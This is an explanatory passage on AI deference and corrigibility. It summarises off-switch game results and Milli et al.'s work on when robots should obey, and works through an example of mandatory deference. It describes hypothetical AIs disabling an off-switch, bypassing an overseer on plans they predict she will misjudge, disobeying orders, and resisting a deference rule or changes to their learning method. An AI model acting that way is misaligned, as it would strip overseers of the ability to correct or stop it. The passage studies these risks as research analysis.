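Responsiveness is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value. The first part of the formula is what the robot gains from her judgment, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

An AI that can predict her decision has less to learn by waiting for it. In the example, consulting a perfectly accurate person raised the value from 8 to 9. An AI that could forecast her verdict without error could get the same 9 by going ahead only when it predicted she would approve. It would have no reason to resist her or to keep her switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their model, where her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide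 for itself.

Modelling asymmetry therefore weakens the case for deference, because the AI learns less from asking the overseer and may be able to predict where she is likely to be wrong. If it predicted that she would misjudge a particular plan, it would have a reason to bypass her on that plan even if she rarely made mistakes.

Designers could make the AI less certain of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this gives the AI more reason to defer to them. Beyond a point, it also makes the AI less useful, because the AI becomes worse at choosing plans worth proposing. This loss grows when the AI has more options.

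### Deference that doesn't depend on estimating human error

In the off-switch example, the AI defers only if it thinks the person is accurate enough. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how a robot might use a person's orders to learn what she wants, and found a method that is unaffected by the robot's estimate of her reliability.

They assume that she usually orders what is best for her but sometimes makes mistakes, less often when a mistake would cost more. Suppose she orders soup three times and salad once. If the difference in value between them is d and her level of error is β, then

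d / β = ln 3, so d ≈ 1.1β

A robot that assumes β is 1 will conclude that she values soup more by 1.1, and one that assumes β is 2 will put the difference at 2.2, but both will serve soup. This method finds only the preferences that best fit her orders, so a wrong estimate of her reliability changes how strong those preferences seem but not their ranking.

The theoretically optimal robot, which would be best if its assumptions were right, also uses its prior beliefs about what people like. If it initially believes that most people prefer salad and that her orders are very unreliable, it may keep serving salad. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that this robot may be the wrong one to build.

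Neither robot always obeys. The soup-serving robot will also serve soup when she asks for salad, because it treats that order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of her can help her more by sometimes disobeying.

But the robot's model may leave out something she cares about. If she wants salad on hot days and the model omits temperature, the robot will overrule a sensible order. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient and did much less harm. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

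They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally, then checks, for each order separately, whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. If the model is adequate, nearly every order should pass this check, so if orders often fail it, the robot treats its model as wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

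This assumes that the person's mistakes are random. If she has blind spots, the robot will misread her preferences, just as a developer would misread an evaluator's preferences by taking their ratings of flawed programs at face value.

A more general case for deference depends on how far designers trust the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI reports 99% confidence in each of its plans, good plans are worth +10 and bad ones −10, and the overseer misjudges 5% of them. If the AI's confidence is justified, making it always defer lowers the expected value of a plan from 9.8 to 9.4, a loss of 0.4. If only 80% of its plans are good, deferring raises the expected value from 6 to 7.5, a gain of 1.5. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the AI is overconfident in this way should therefore want it always to defer, whatever the AI thinks of the overseer.

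An AI that follows its own estimates would still prefer to be free of such a rule, because it estimates that the rule loses 0.4 each time. It wouldn't trust the person who made the rule, in the sense that Demski and colleagues use, and it would have a reason to change the rule or her mind. Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty about values. An AI could be willing to learn what people want and still resist changes to its learning method, even if that method were flawed.
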